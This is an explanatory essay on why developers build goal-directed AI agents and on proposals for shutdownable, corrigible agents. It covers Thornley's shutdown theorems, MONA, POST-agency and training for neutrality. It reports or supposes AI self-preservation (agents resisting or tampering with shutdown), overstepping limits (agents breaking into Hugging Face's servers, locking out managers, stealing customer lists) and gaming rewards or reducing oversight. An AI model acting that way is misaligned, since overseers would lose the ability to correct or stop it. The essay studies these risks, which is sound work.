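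Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that a different danger could come earlier. A model might seek power without any calculation, because it has taken on a power-hungry character from human writing or because reinforcement learning has rewarded gaining power. Its abilities might also be uneven, since models are very good at self-contained tasks where they can check the result, such as hacking, and much worse at judging whether an action will help a larger plan. Such a model could skillfully carry out each dangerous step of a plan that could never work.

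Carlsmith's comparison of going rogue with the best alternative shows what bad judgement can do. Suppose an agent has a satisfaction of 60, an ambition of 200, an inhibition of 20 and a failure aversion of 50. If it correctly puts its chance of success at 1 percent, going rogue is worth

0.01 × (200 − 20) − 0.99 × 50 ≈ −48

which is far below 60, so it stays at work. If it wrongly puts the chance at 90 percent, the same plan is worth

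0.9 × (200 − 20) − 0.1 × 50 = 157

and it goes ahead. It will almost certainly fail, but people will have to live with whatever it breaks along the way.

The Hugging Face attack supports the part of Taylor's argument about uneven ability. The agents were skilled enough to break into a company's servers, but they did so to learn about a check that OpenAI had never put in place, and Wijk and colleagues found that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help. The attack gives little support to the part about motives, since most of these agents seem to have wanted access for the sake of their scores.

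AI systems' poor judgement may also be protecting people for now. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that this hasn't turned into scheming, where an AI secretly works towards its own goals while appearing loyal, largely because the models reason poorly about questions that no experiment or proof can settle. If Taylor and williawa are both right, better reasoning would lead to fewer hopeless attempts and more well-planned ones. Taylor recommends more effort to control the options open to AI systems. This precaution works against a foolish agent today and may help people prepare for a shrewder one later.

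## Why would developers build such agents anyway?

Developers have kept making their agents more capable since the break-in at Hugging Face, though some describe the break-in as a warning. They want agents that finish long and difficult jobs, not agents that seek power against their owners' wishes. Their rivals want the same, and many developers expect to keep the danger under control. Only some of these motives favour agents with goals about the future over other kinds of AI.

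In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI that plans towards objectives and understands what power could do for it. Such AI is useful, the cheapest way to build other useful AI may produce it, and it could arise as an unintended by-product. He counts all three as incentives. Similarly, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables if people pay well for tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

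### Jobs that no list of instructions covers

Planning is most valuable in complex, unfamiliar situations that leave little room for trial and error. Carlsmith's examples are selling a new product, running a scientific experiment and pursuing a military goal. Suppose the managers of the coffee-machine firm want their agent to open a branch in another city by October, but the building permit is late. The agent can wait, look for other premises or hire a lawyer, and nobody specified in advance which to do. To choose well, it has to predict how each option would affect the opening date.

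The agent will also do better if it knows who can speed up the permit and what the landlord is afraid of. Carlsmith calls this kind of knowledge strategic awareness. The agent could use the same knowledge to work out what it could do with more money or fewer people watching it, so developers can't easily give it only the useful part. Training on text from the internet makes this even harder, because the text covers nearly everything about how people run the world.

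Developers may also build such agents to save money. Most useful tasks probably don't have much training data, so automating them one at a time would be slow. Training one general planner and adapting it to each task could be cheaper, even for tasks that need no planning.

Carlsmith has doubts about these arguments. People have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires, because they reason from how humans do it. Self-driving cars manage without much of the broad understanding that driving seems to require. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't require planning, at least at present levels of performance. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness as a reason to build such agents, and says he would be considerably comforted if planning AI turned out not to be uniquely useful.

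A company could also build a planner from parts that don't individually pursue its goal. In Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, one system generates plans and another predicts how each would affect the company's long-term earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. None of these systems is trying to raise earnings, but together they choose plans by their effect on earnings. People can intervene between the steps, which is a real advantage, but the combined system still has a goal about the future.

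### What a short-sighted agent would cost

A developer who builds something like the approval agent, which cares only about how its next step looks, may give up a lot of capability. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines two teams. Team A trains its AI only on how good each proposed step looks to a supervisor, who judges it before anyone carries it out. Team B builds the most powerful AI it can. Byrnes expects Team B's AI to be far more capable once the systems are advanced enough to transform the world, and he doubts that Team A's could do anything significant.

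His reason is that Team A's AI would be much stranger than an employee who doesn't care about the project. Even a lazy employee knows that people will read an email and may reply to it. Byrnes compares the AI to someone who believes the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then send them to heaven or hell based on that one email. They care about what would happen afterwards only so far as the boss foresees it.

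Suppose such an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This could be the step the project needs, but a supervisor who hasn't done the design work would have to redo much of the project to distinguish it from a thousand other proposals that sound just as sensible. Similarly, if the AI proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules, the supervisor can judge whether the purchase sounds helpful, but not whether the AI already knows the answer. The supervisor would also tend to reject steps that are good for reasons no person understands yet, such as the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo made in a famous game.

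Byrnes hedges this argument heavily. He assumes that future AI will learn by reinforcement and planning, much as he thinks brains do, and says readers who expect something closer to language models may reach a different conclusion. Present systems could lose no capability, or even gain some. He also worries that his complaints have good answers that he didn't look hard enough for. In his examples, the work that would suffer is work where the agent knows more than its supervisor, which is also the work customers would pay most for.

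### People as the slowest part

Another alternative is to have AI recommend actions and let people take them. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps. A tool works out which action would score best and displays it, whereas an agent also takes that action. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools, partly because waiting for people to act is slow.

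Suppose the sales agent takes an hour to draft an offer to a customer, and a manager takes another hour to approve it. Making the agent a hundred times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 60.6, so the process is not quite twice as fast. If the firm also removes the manager, the total falls to 0.6 minutes. The faster the agent becomes, the greater the speedup from removing the manager.

The manager may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Eventually, people just prepared the openings and left the rest to the program.

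Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can choose not to act, and it can also choose what to learn from. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs fewer patients than one of fixed size. Similarly, an AI that picks its own data and experiments should learn more from the same amount of computation.

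This argument is weaker evidence than it seems that developers will build dangerous agents. Branwen counts a neural network's focusing on one part of an image as an action, but that requires no preference about how the world will be next year. Language models also get much of their ability from predicting text that someone else chose. The argument about speed is stronger, but it shows only that customers want AI that acts without asking for approval. A program can trade shares on its own without having a goal that extends beyond the next few seconds.

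### What the work is worth

The best evidence of demand for agents that can do longer work comes from tests on jobs people have paid for. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

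Revenue has grown quickly too. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. These figures don't separate agents from chatbots, so they are weak evidence about agents. But a company with such large spending commitments has a strong reason to sell whatever customers will pay most for, and a finished project is worth more to most firms than advice on how to do it. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation, that developers make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

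In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes puts the market for AI that could invent new sciences and industries, as humanity has done, at a quadrillion dollars, ten times his figure for the present world economy. The number is a rhetorical guess, not a forecast. He argues that with so much to gain, researchers won't stop at imitation if it turns out to have a limit.

Developers also want agents for their own use, because agents can do AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. A company could want capable research agents even if it never sold one, since they help it build its next model sooner. This motive is hard to separate from competition,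 because the main value of building a model sooner is having it before competitors do.

### Two developers who would both prefer to wait

Competition can lead developers to take a risk that all of them would rather avoid. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build a powerful agent now or hold back until it is safer. The figures here are invented. If both make the same choice, they share the market and earn 50 each. If only one goes ahead, it earns 90 and the other earns 10. Each developer that goes ahead adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost both of them 200. Subtracting the expected cost of disaster gives these results:

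| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −10, B gets 70 |
| **A goes ahead** | A gets 70, B gets −10 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

A does better by going ahead whether B holds back (70 instead of 50) or goes ahead (10 instead of −10). The same is true for B, so both go ahead and get 10 each, although each would have gotten 50 if both had held back.

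Going ahead always earns a developer 40 more than holding back, and it costs the extra risk multiplied by the harm. A developer therefore goes ahead when

extra risk × harm of disaster < 40

In the table, the left side is 0.1 × 200 = 20. If the harm were 1,000, the left side would be 100, and both developers would hold back even without an agreement. But a developer that thinks its own agent adds only 2 percentage points of risk gets 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 and goes ahead. If there were ten developers instead of two, only one would need to be this optimistic for development to start.

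Holding back can also look pointless once another developer has started. Suppose the harm is 1,000 and the first developer to go ahead adds 10 percentage points of risk, but the second adds only 2, because the disaster may happen anyway. Neither would start alone, since that would mean an expected loss of 100 for a gain of 40. If A has already started, though, B gains 40 by joining and loses only 20. Here, both would wait if each could be sure that the other was waiting, so they need a way to check on each other. In the original table, even perfect information wouldn't help, and the payoffs would have to change.

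Real developers describe their position in similar terms. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse, and that not building AI may just leave it to authoritarian powers. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). People in the situation in the table would have good reason to ask for government help, because a government can punish whoever goes ahead. Amodei adds that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

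The table leaves out any reward for being careful, such as a good reputation. If that were worth more than 20, holding back would become the better choice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and other companies copy them to compete. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting effect but objects that Anthropic leads this race by also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do both.

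### A six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic provided an example of how much one company will give up by itself. Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. No incident had prompted the decision. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

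Amodei called a six-week pause very substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay.

The delay improves safety much less than this suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because the company delays only one training run and continues the rest of its research.

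Anthropic's other commitment may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after developing a new frontier model before using it to develop better ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 126. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

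In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might add a year or two. The estimated delays are all much shorter, although they depend on a model of something that has never happened. Anthropic has shown that a leading developer will accept a commercial cost for safety without waiting for its rivals. But a company acting alone gets little in return, since it may lose half its lead to gain a few days.

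### Believing the danger is manageable

A developer may also go ahead because it doesn't think it is building the dangerous kind of agent. Amodei's website describes Anthropic as dedicated to building AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable and safe". A steerable agent would let people correct it, so a company that expects to build one expects a useful agent that doesn't resist control. Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends on people's choices, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

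In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes describes a large group of people, loosely associated in his view with Anthropic's employees, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at between 5 and 50 percent. He says they expect ruthless AI only if something goes wrong, such as careless programming, bad actors or a race to the bottom. A careful person who believes this can sensibly conclude that it is better to build AI than to leave it to careless people. Byrnes expects AI to be ruthless by default, so he doesn't think care will be enough.

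Mowshowitz objects that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that good management can make AI safe. He adds that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei's business interest in the claim is a reason to scrutinize it more closely, but it could still be true. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

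Amodei has also changed his mind, against his own interests, about how fast AI should be developed. He thought proposals in 2023 to pause AI made little sense, because studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants the whole industry to slow down, partly because AI has begun to speed up AI research and partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. But he still thinks AI should be built, and he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

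Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, no company can make its agents safe enough just by being more careful than its rivals. Nobody can yet tell how long the work will take, so developers can hold the more convenient view in good faith.

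### How far ahead does paid work look?

None of these motives requires an agent that cares about the year 3000, and ordinary financial discounting supports Carlsmith's doubts about the commercial case for unlimited horizons. An investor who expects a return of 8 percent a year values a dollar of profit in five years at about 68 cents today, and a dollar in fifty years at about 2 cents, so almost nobody will pay extra for an agent that looks more than fifty years ahead.

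Some paid work has goals that are years away. Carlsmith mentions helping a company grow over the next five years and managing a retirement portfolio. Customers may also want an agent to look beyond the end of its contract. For example, the coffee-machine firm's agent might use a December discount to bring January's orders forward. The managers could prevent this by making the agent care about next year as well, which lengthens its horizon.

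Whether such a horizon makes power worth seeking depends on how fast the agent works. Suppose the sales agent could secretly break into a rival's customer database. The break-in would take 20 days and then bring in $4,000 of extra sales a day, but the expected cost of discovery is $400,000. Recovering that cost would take another 100 days, so the break-in pays off only if the agent looks more than 120 days ahead. It would be worthwhile for an agent with a yearly target but not for one with a one-week task.

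Now suppose a later model can break in within 2 days and hides so well that the expected cost is $40,000. Ten days of extra sales would cover that, so the break-in is worthwhile if the model's horizon is longer than 12 days. The customer hasn't changed the job, but a monthly target is now long enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on tasks that lasted days.

Taking over the world would take longer than breaking into a database, and it would be much riskier for any agent that might fail. Commercial demand therefore gives developers good reason to build agents that would gain from modest amounts of illegitimate power, but only a weak reason to build agents that would want total power. The difference between these two kinds of agent shrinks as agents become faster and more likely to succeed. Training may also give an agent a longer horizon than customers asked for.

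Developers can't remove the danger by giving an agent a general dislike of power. As Carlsmith notes, an AI that runs a company can't be averse to every kind of power-seeking, only to the unintended kinds. It has to win customers, borrow money and hire staff, and it may have to buy a competitor. The company using the agent wants it to outbid a rival for a warehouse, but not to read the rival's email to learn its bid.

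## Can an agent be useful without the dangerous incentives?

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets out three requirements for a useful agent that people can stop. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it must not try to prevent or cause the press, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley then proves three theorems that suggest these requirements are hard to combine.

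### Why useful agents care about their off switch

Suppose an agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. By the first theorem, an agent that prefers what would happen without a press will reliably try to prevent it, and an agent that prefers what would happen after a press will reliably try to cause it. The warehouse robot did one or the other, depending on whether a better robot would replace it. The theorem also covers agents without exact utilities. It applies when, among other conditions, the agent's preferences aren't circular, it thinks at least one step ahead, and it has no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

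An agent with no preference between the two outcomes would have no reason to touch the button. The second theorem implies that such agents are rare if their preferences are complete, meaning they have no preferential gaps. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short-run outcome with a long-run outcome. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, adding a fact to either side breaks the tie. Each short-run outcome can therefore tie with at most one long-run outcome. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

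The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the same agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and sees no difference between stopping tonight and running for another day without discovering anything. It would then give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown tonight, so that it could discover 101 tomorrow. Developers can't rely on such losses to deter a patient agent from tampering, and an agent without any patience would be of little use.

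Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog that wants to eat something it finds on a walk may still drop it on command. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but also prefer to obey once someone asks it to shut down. Such an agent cares whether it tampers with the button after a request, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that developers could be confident of the result. If they penalised an agent for blocking access to the button until it stopped, it might have learned to dislike tampering in general, or only to dislike blocking access. In the second case, it could still talk people out of pressing the button with misleading arguments, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. Thorstad is right that the theorem gives no reason to expect agents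 to lack respect for people's requests. But developers still need a way to tell whether an agent has that respect, and it could behave well in training with or without it.

The theorems are also useful for finding solutions, since a safe agent has to violate at least one of their conditions. The proposals below do this in different ways. Byrnes and Carlsmith want agents that care about more than the outcome of tampering, Google DeepMind's method makes agents that aren't patient, and Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences.

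### Early work on corrigibility

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues gave a demanding definition of corrigibility. As Thorstad lists their conditions, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

An agent can accept shutdown and still fail the condition about repairs. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to an agent's utility so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as carrying on. If carrying on is worth 0.9 to the warehouse robot, so is shutting down, and the robot gains nothing by disabling its switch. However, it also gains nothing from having a working switch. If the switch breaks and the time spent fixing it would lower the robot's score to 0.89,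 the robot leaves it broken. Byrnes mentions this flaw in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* and calls the method progress but not a complete solution.

Byrnes warns that an agent built to want whatever its overseer wants might resist shutdown, kill the overseer, take the overseer's brain apart to learn exactly which future the overseer preferred, and then create that future. The agent copies the overseer's preference over future states, but that preference doesn't include the overseer staying in charge along the way.

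A more hopeful model, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a request to shut down as evidence about what they want. Suppose a plan is worth 20 if it goes well and −1,000 if it ends in disaster, and the agent puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent. The plan's expected value is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8, so the agent carries on. If a request to stop raises its estimate to 10 percent, the expected value falls to 18 − 100 = −82, and the agent shuts down willingly. Thorstad thinks many agents would respond this way, especially if people could express how worried they were.

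The model works only while the agent believes the overseer knows something it doesn't. An agent that is sure it understands what people want learns nothing from the request. It still values the plan at 9.8 and carries on, even if it has misunderstood them. Safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

### Scoring plans for results and for control

Byrnes doubts that any ranking of future states can make an agent corrigible, so he proposes an agent that wants paperclips and also lets people correct it. The agent gives each plan one score for how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and another for how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

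Suppose the agent in the coffee-machine firm scores each plan from 0 to 1 on sales and on the managers' control. An honest plan gets 0.7 for sales and 0.95 for control. Locking the managers out until December gets 0.95 for sales and 0.05 for control. With equal weights, the honest plan wins by 0.825 to 0.5. But if sales count for 90 percent of the total, the lockout wins by 0.86 to 0.725. A minimum score for control would prevent this trade, and Byrnes allows for a more complicated rule than an average.

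The agent would learn what "control" means from books and videos, much as people do. Byrnes expects trouble when only some of the usual features of control are present. For example, the managers might hold every password but approve whatever the agent suggests because they no longer understand the business. The agent could give such plans a lower rating or ask a person about them. Byrnes calls this an important, hard and open question, and he isn't certain that remaining in control is the right idea. He suggests that it might work better combined with others, such as being helpful or behaving as the programmers intended.

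Nobody has reported a test of this design. One commenter complained that it is far too abstract and said Byrnes should write the preference for human control as a mathematical function in a toy world. The commenter added that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, had tried harder and more concretely without success. The challenge is fair because most of the difficulty is in the second score. Byrnes can answer that people combine the two kinds of preference all the time, but he agrees that nobody yet knows how to make the details work reliably.

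### Refusing to go rogue

Carlsmith would build the safeguard into how an agent judges its actions. His agent checks each action and rejects any that doesn't follow its instructions. It doesn't try to maximise how often it follows instructions over its lifetime. Suppose a manager orders the sales agent to shut down, but the agent could obey a thousand later orders if it ignored this one. An agent maximising obedience would ignore the order. Carlsmith's agent shuts down, because ignoring the order would be disobedient now. Similarly, an agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie today even if its honesty will predictably lead it to tell five lies later.

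Such an agent can still work towards distant results. If someone tells it to earn money over the next ten years, planning ten years ahead is part of following the instruction. Carlsmith compares the agent to a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children's lives because virtue requires it. The agent has no long-term goal beyond its instructions, and different copies will often have different tasks.

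Agents driven by virtue or obedience therefore only partly escape instrumental convergence. They have little use for power when they have no task or a short one, but on a ten-year task power would help them as much as it would help any other agent, and their safety would depend on their refusing to take it in the wrong ways. Carlsmith also accepts that if an agent had very many easy routes to power, even perfect human virtue might not rule out all of them. For example, an honest and very competent agent might end up running a firm because its managers gladly handed it one decision after another.

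Carlsmith is optimistic because he thinks refusing bad actions tolerates more error than pursuing a perfect future. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machine learning will give AI strange motives, and that a superintelligent AI acting on even slightly wrong values would create a worthless world. Carlsmith accepts this for long-term goals that an AI pursues to the limit. But he points out that an image classifier can recognise nearly every photograph of a cat without sharing people's exact concept of a cat. Finding the most cat-like image possible would probably be harder, because the search would exploit any flaw in the classifier's concept. He thinks refusing to go rogue is more like recognising cats. An AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in a few odd cases, could still be honest in every situation that matters.

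Carlsmith's evidence is that current models behave fairly well in situations somewhat unlike their training. He wrote this in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents often recognised that their actions were outside their task and took them anyway. They gave too little weight to avoiding actions they could identify as bad, a kind of failure Carlsmith also discusses. He thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, because an agent that gives infinite weight to a rule may be too cautious to be useful. An agent with an absolute ban on assisting crime might refuse to send any invoice, since there is always a tiny chance that the customer is laundering money. The weight has to be high enough to outweigh the benefits of power but low enough for the agent to do its work. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange AI systems that are smarter than people to turn down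 opportunities for power.

### Short horizons with borrowed foresight

The approval agent avoids long-term schemes by looking only at its current step, but it may also miss good long-term plans. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes a way to train such an agent so that a supervisor supplies the foresight.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward on Tuesday also strengthens the behaviour on Monday that led to it. Under MONA, Monday's behaviour depends only on two numbers available for that step. One is the immediate reward, and the other is the supervisor's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects:

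MONA reward = immediate reward + approval

Suppose the sales agent is training in a simulated firm. On Monday it can copy a rival's customer list, which loses 1 point of work that day and brings in 10 points of sales on Tuesday. Or it can phone old customers, which brings in 1 point on Monday and 4 on Tuesday. Ordinary training favours copying the list, by 9 points to 5. With MONA, a supervisor who sees no good reason to copy the list gives no approval for it, so copying scores −1. If the supervisor thinks the calls will bring in another 3 points later, calling scores 4. Tuesday's sales never make the agent more likely to copy the list, even if the supervisor doesn't know what the list was for.

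The method replaces multi-step schemes with a smaller problem, which is that an agent can still try to win undeserved approval within one step, for instance by describing the list misleadingly. The researchers expect this to be easier to deal with because the supervisor has to understand only one step, not a long plan. Developers can also choose how much of the agent's foresight comes from training on later rewards and how much from approval, but there is a trade-off. If training credits an action with rewards from even one day later, the agent again has an incentive to steal the list.

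The main weakness of this approach is that the supervisor may not recognise a good step, as in Byrnes's example of the aeroplane and its bolts. The agent relies on the supervisor to judge what will help in the long run, and the supervisor may know less than the agent does. Training with a short horizon is also not guaranteed to produce an agent with a short horizon. But an agent is less likely to learn to make plans with several steps if such plans never increased its reward in training. Carlsmith suggests using agents with short horizons to monitor other AI systems and help with alignment research.

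### Not caring how long one runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a backup in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The agent would have preferences only between courses of action in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, it might prefer making ten paperclips to making five if both runs last a week, but it would have no preference between a one-week run and a two-week run, however many paperclips either produced.

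This is a very large preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley argues that a competent agent still wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In the real world, resisting might fail, and an agent that doesn't resist might still not be shut down. Both actions therefore leave some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one, and the agent is choosing between two sets of probabilities over the same lengths.

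Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short run | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a long run | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips in a short run | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a long run | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in each comparison, so it always allows shutdown. Resisting would only make a long run more likely, and the agent won't give up a paperclip for that, just as someone who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally won't bribe the server to favour one. With some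 further conditions, the agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die.

This result holds only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off, whatever the length of the run. Resistance usually takes time or energy, but some forms of it might gain the agent at least as much as they use up. If the sales agent breaks into the firm's security system, it may find both the off switch and a list of rich customers. The list raises sales in both short and long runs, so the agent has a reason to break in even though it doesn't care about surviving. Thornley's proposal removes the incentive to stay in operation, but not the incentive to gather resources that are useful within a run of any given length.

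### Training an agent to be neutral

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way of training this neutrality. An agent plays many rounds in the same small grid, where it collects coins before it shuts down. A button in the grid delays the shutdown. The reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, i is the number of the round, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds. In the third round, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember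 earlier rounds, so its best option is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

After this training, Cullen and colleagues tested the agents on grids they had never seen. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. The agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 with two learning algorithms, while agents with ordinary training scored 0. They also collected about 74 percent of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 67 and 64 percent for the ordinary agents. The researchers hadn't expected this advantage, and suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from relying too much on details of the training grids.

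They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of similar choices. In 1,000 new cases, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, and never chose a worse option. With ordinary training, the model chose the long run every time.

Another test, closer to the actual worry, used 100 scenarios in which the language model could earn a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The model with ordinary training did so 91 percent of the time, and the neutral one 47 percent of the time. That is a large drop, but Thornley's theory predicts that a competent neutral agent would never give anything up to resist shutdown. A rate near one half looks more like choosing at random between a short run and a long one. The model may have learned to vary its choice of length without learning how to act when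 both lengths are possible whatever it does. Cullen and colleagues plan to test how models act in that situation in future work, along with larger models and more realistic tasks.

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes an agent much less useful. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which would let it collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral one presses it only some of the time. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues would still give the neutral agent a perfect score for usefulness, because they compare it with the best result for whichever length it chose. They acknowledge that counting total coins would better fit the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent would have to prefer longer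 runs to do well on that measure.

How much this matters outside a grid depends on how often an agent has to extend its own operation to do its job. If the sales agent's software licence expires in June, a neutral agent wouldn't spend the firm's money just to keep itself running, so a manager would have to renew it. That seems a minor inconvenience, but it would be a bigger problem for a spacecraft that nobody could reach for repairs. Thornley expects neutral agents to be useful in most work because they still pursue their goals well for as long as they run, but nobody has tested this outside simple settings.

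### Predicting without acting

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the *Science* proposal to restrict long-term planning agents, wants to avoid building an agent at all. His Scientist AI would form theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. Its training wouldn't reward it for making the world turn out a particular way. Unlike the imitator, which may reproduce people's goals along with their skills, it would treat what people say as something to explain rather than an example to follow.

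Bengio also wants to use such a system to guard against agents. Before the sales agent sent an email, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the email would cause serious harm, and block it if the chance was too high. To do this, the Scientist AI would need to foresee the effects of an agent's plans, even though the agent might be more capable.

People could also turn the predictor into an agent. If the firm's managers kept asking it which email would raise sales most, and a program automatically sent the email it named, the combined system would choose actions by their results, like Carlsmith's automated chief executive. A forecast can also change what it describes, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money. Developers would have to make sure that training never favoured self-fulfilling forecasts.

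### Loopholes, strange situations and successors

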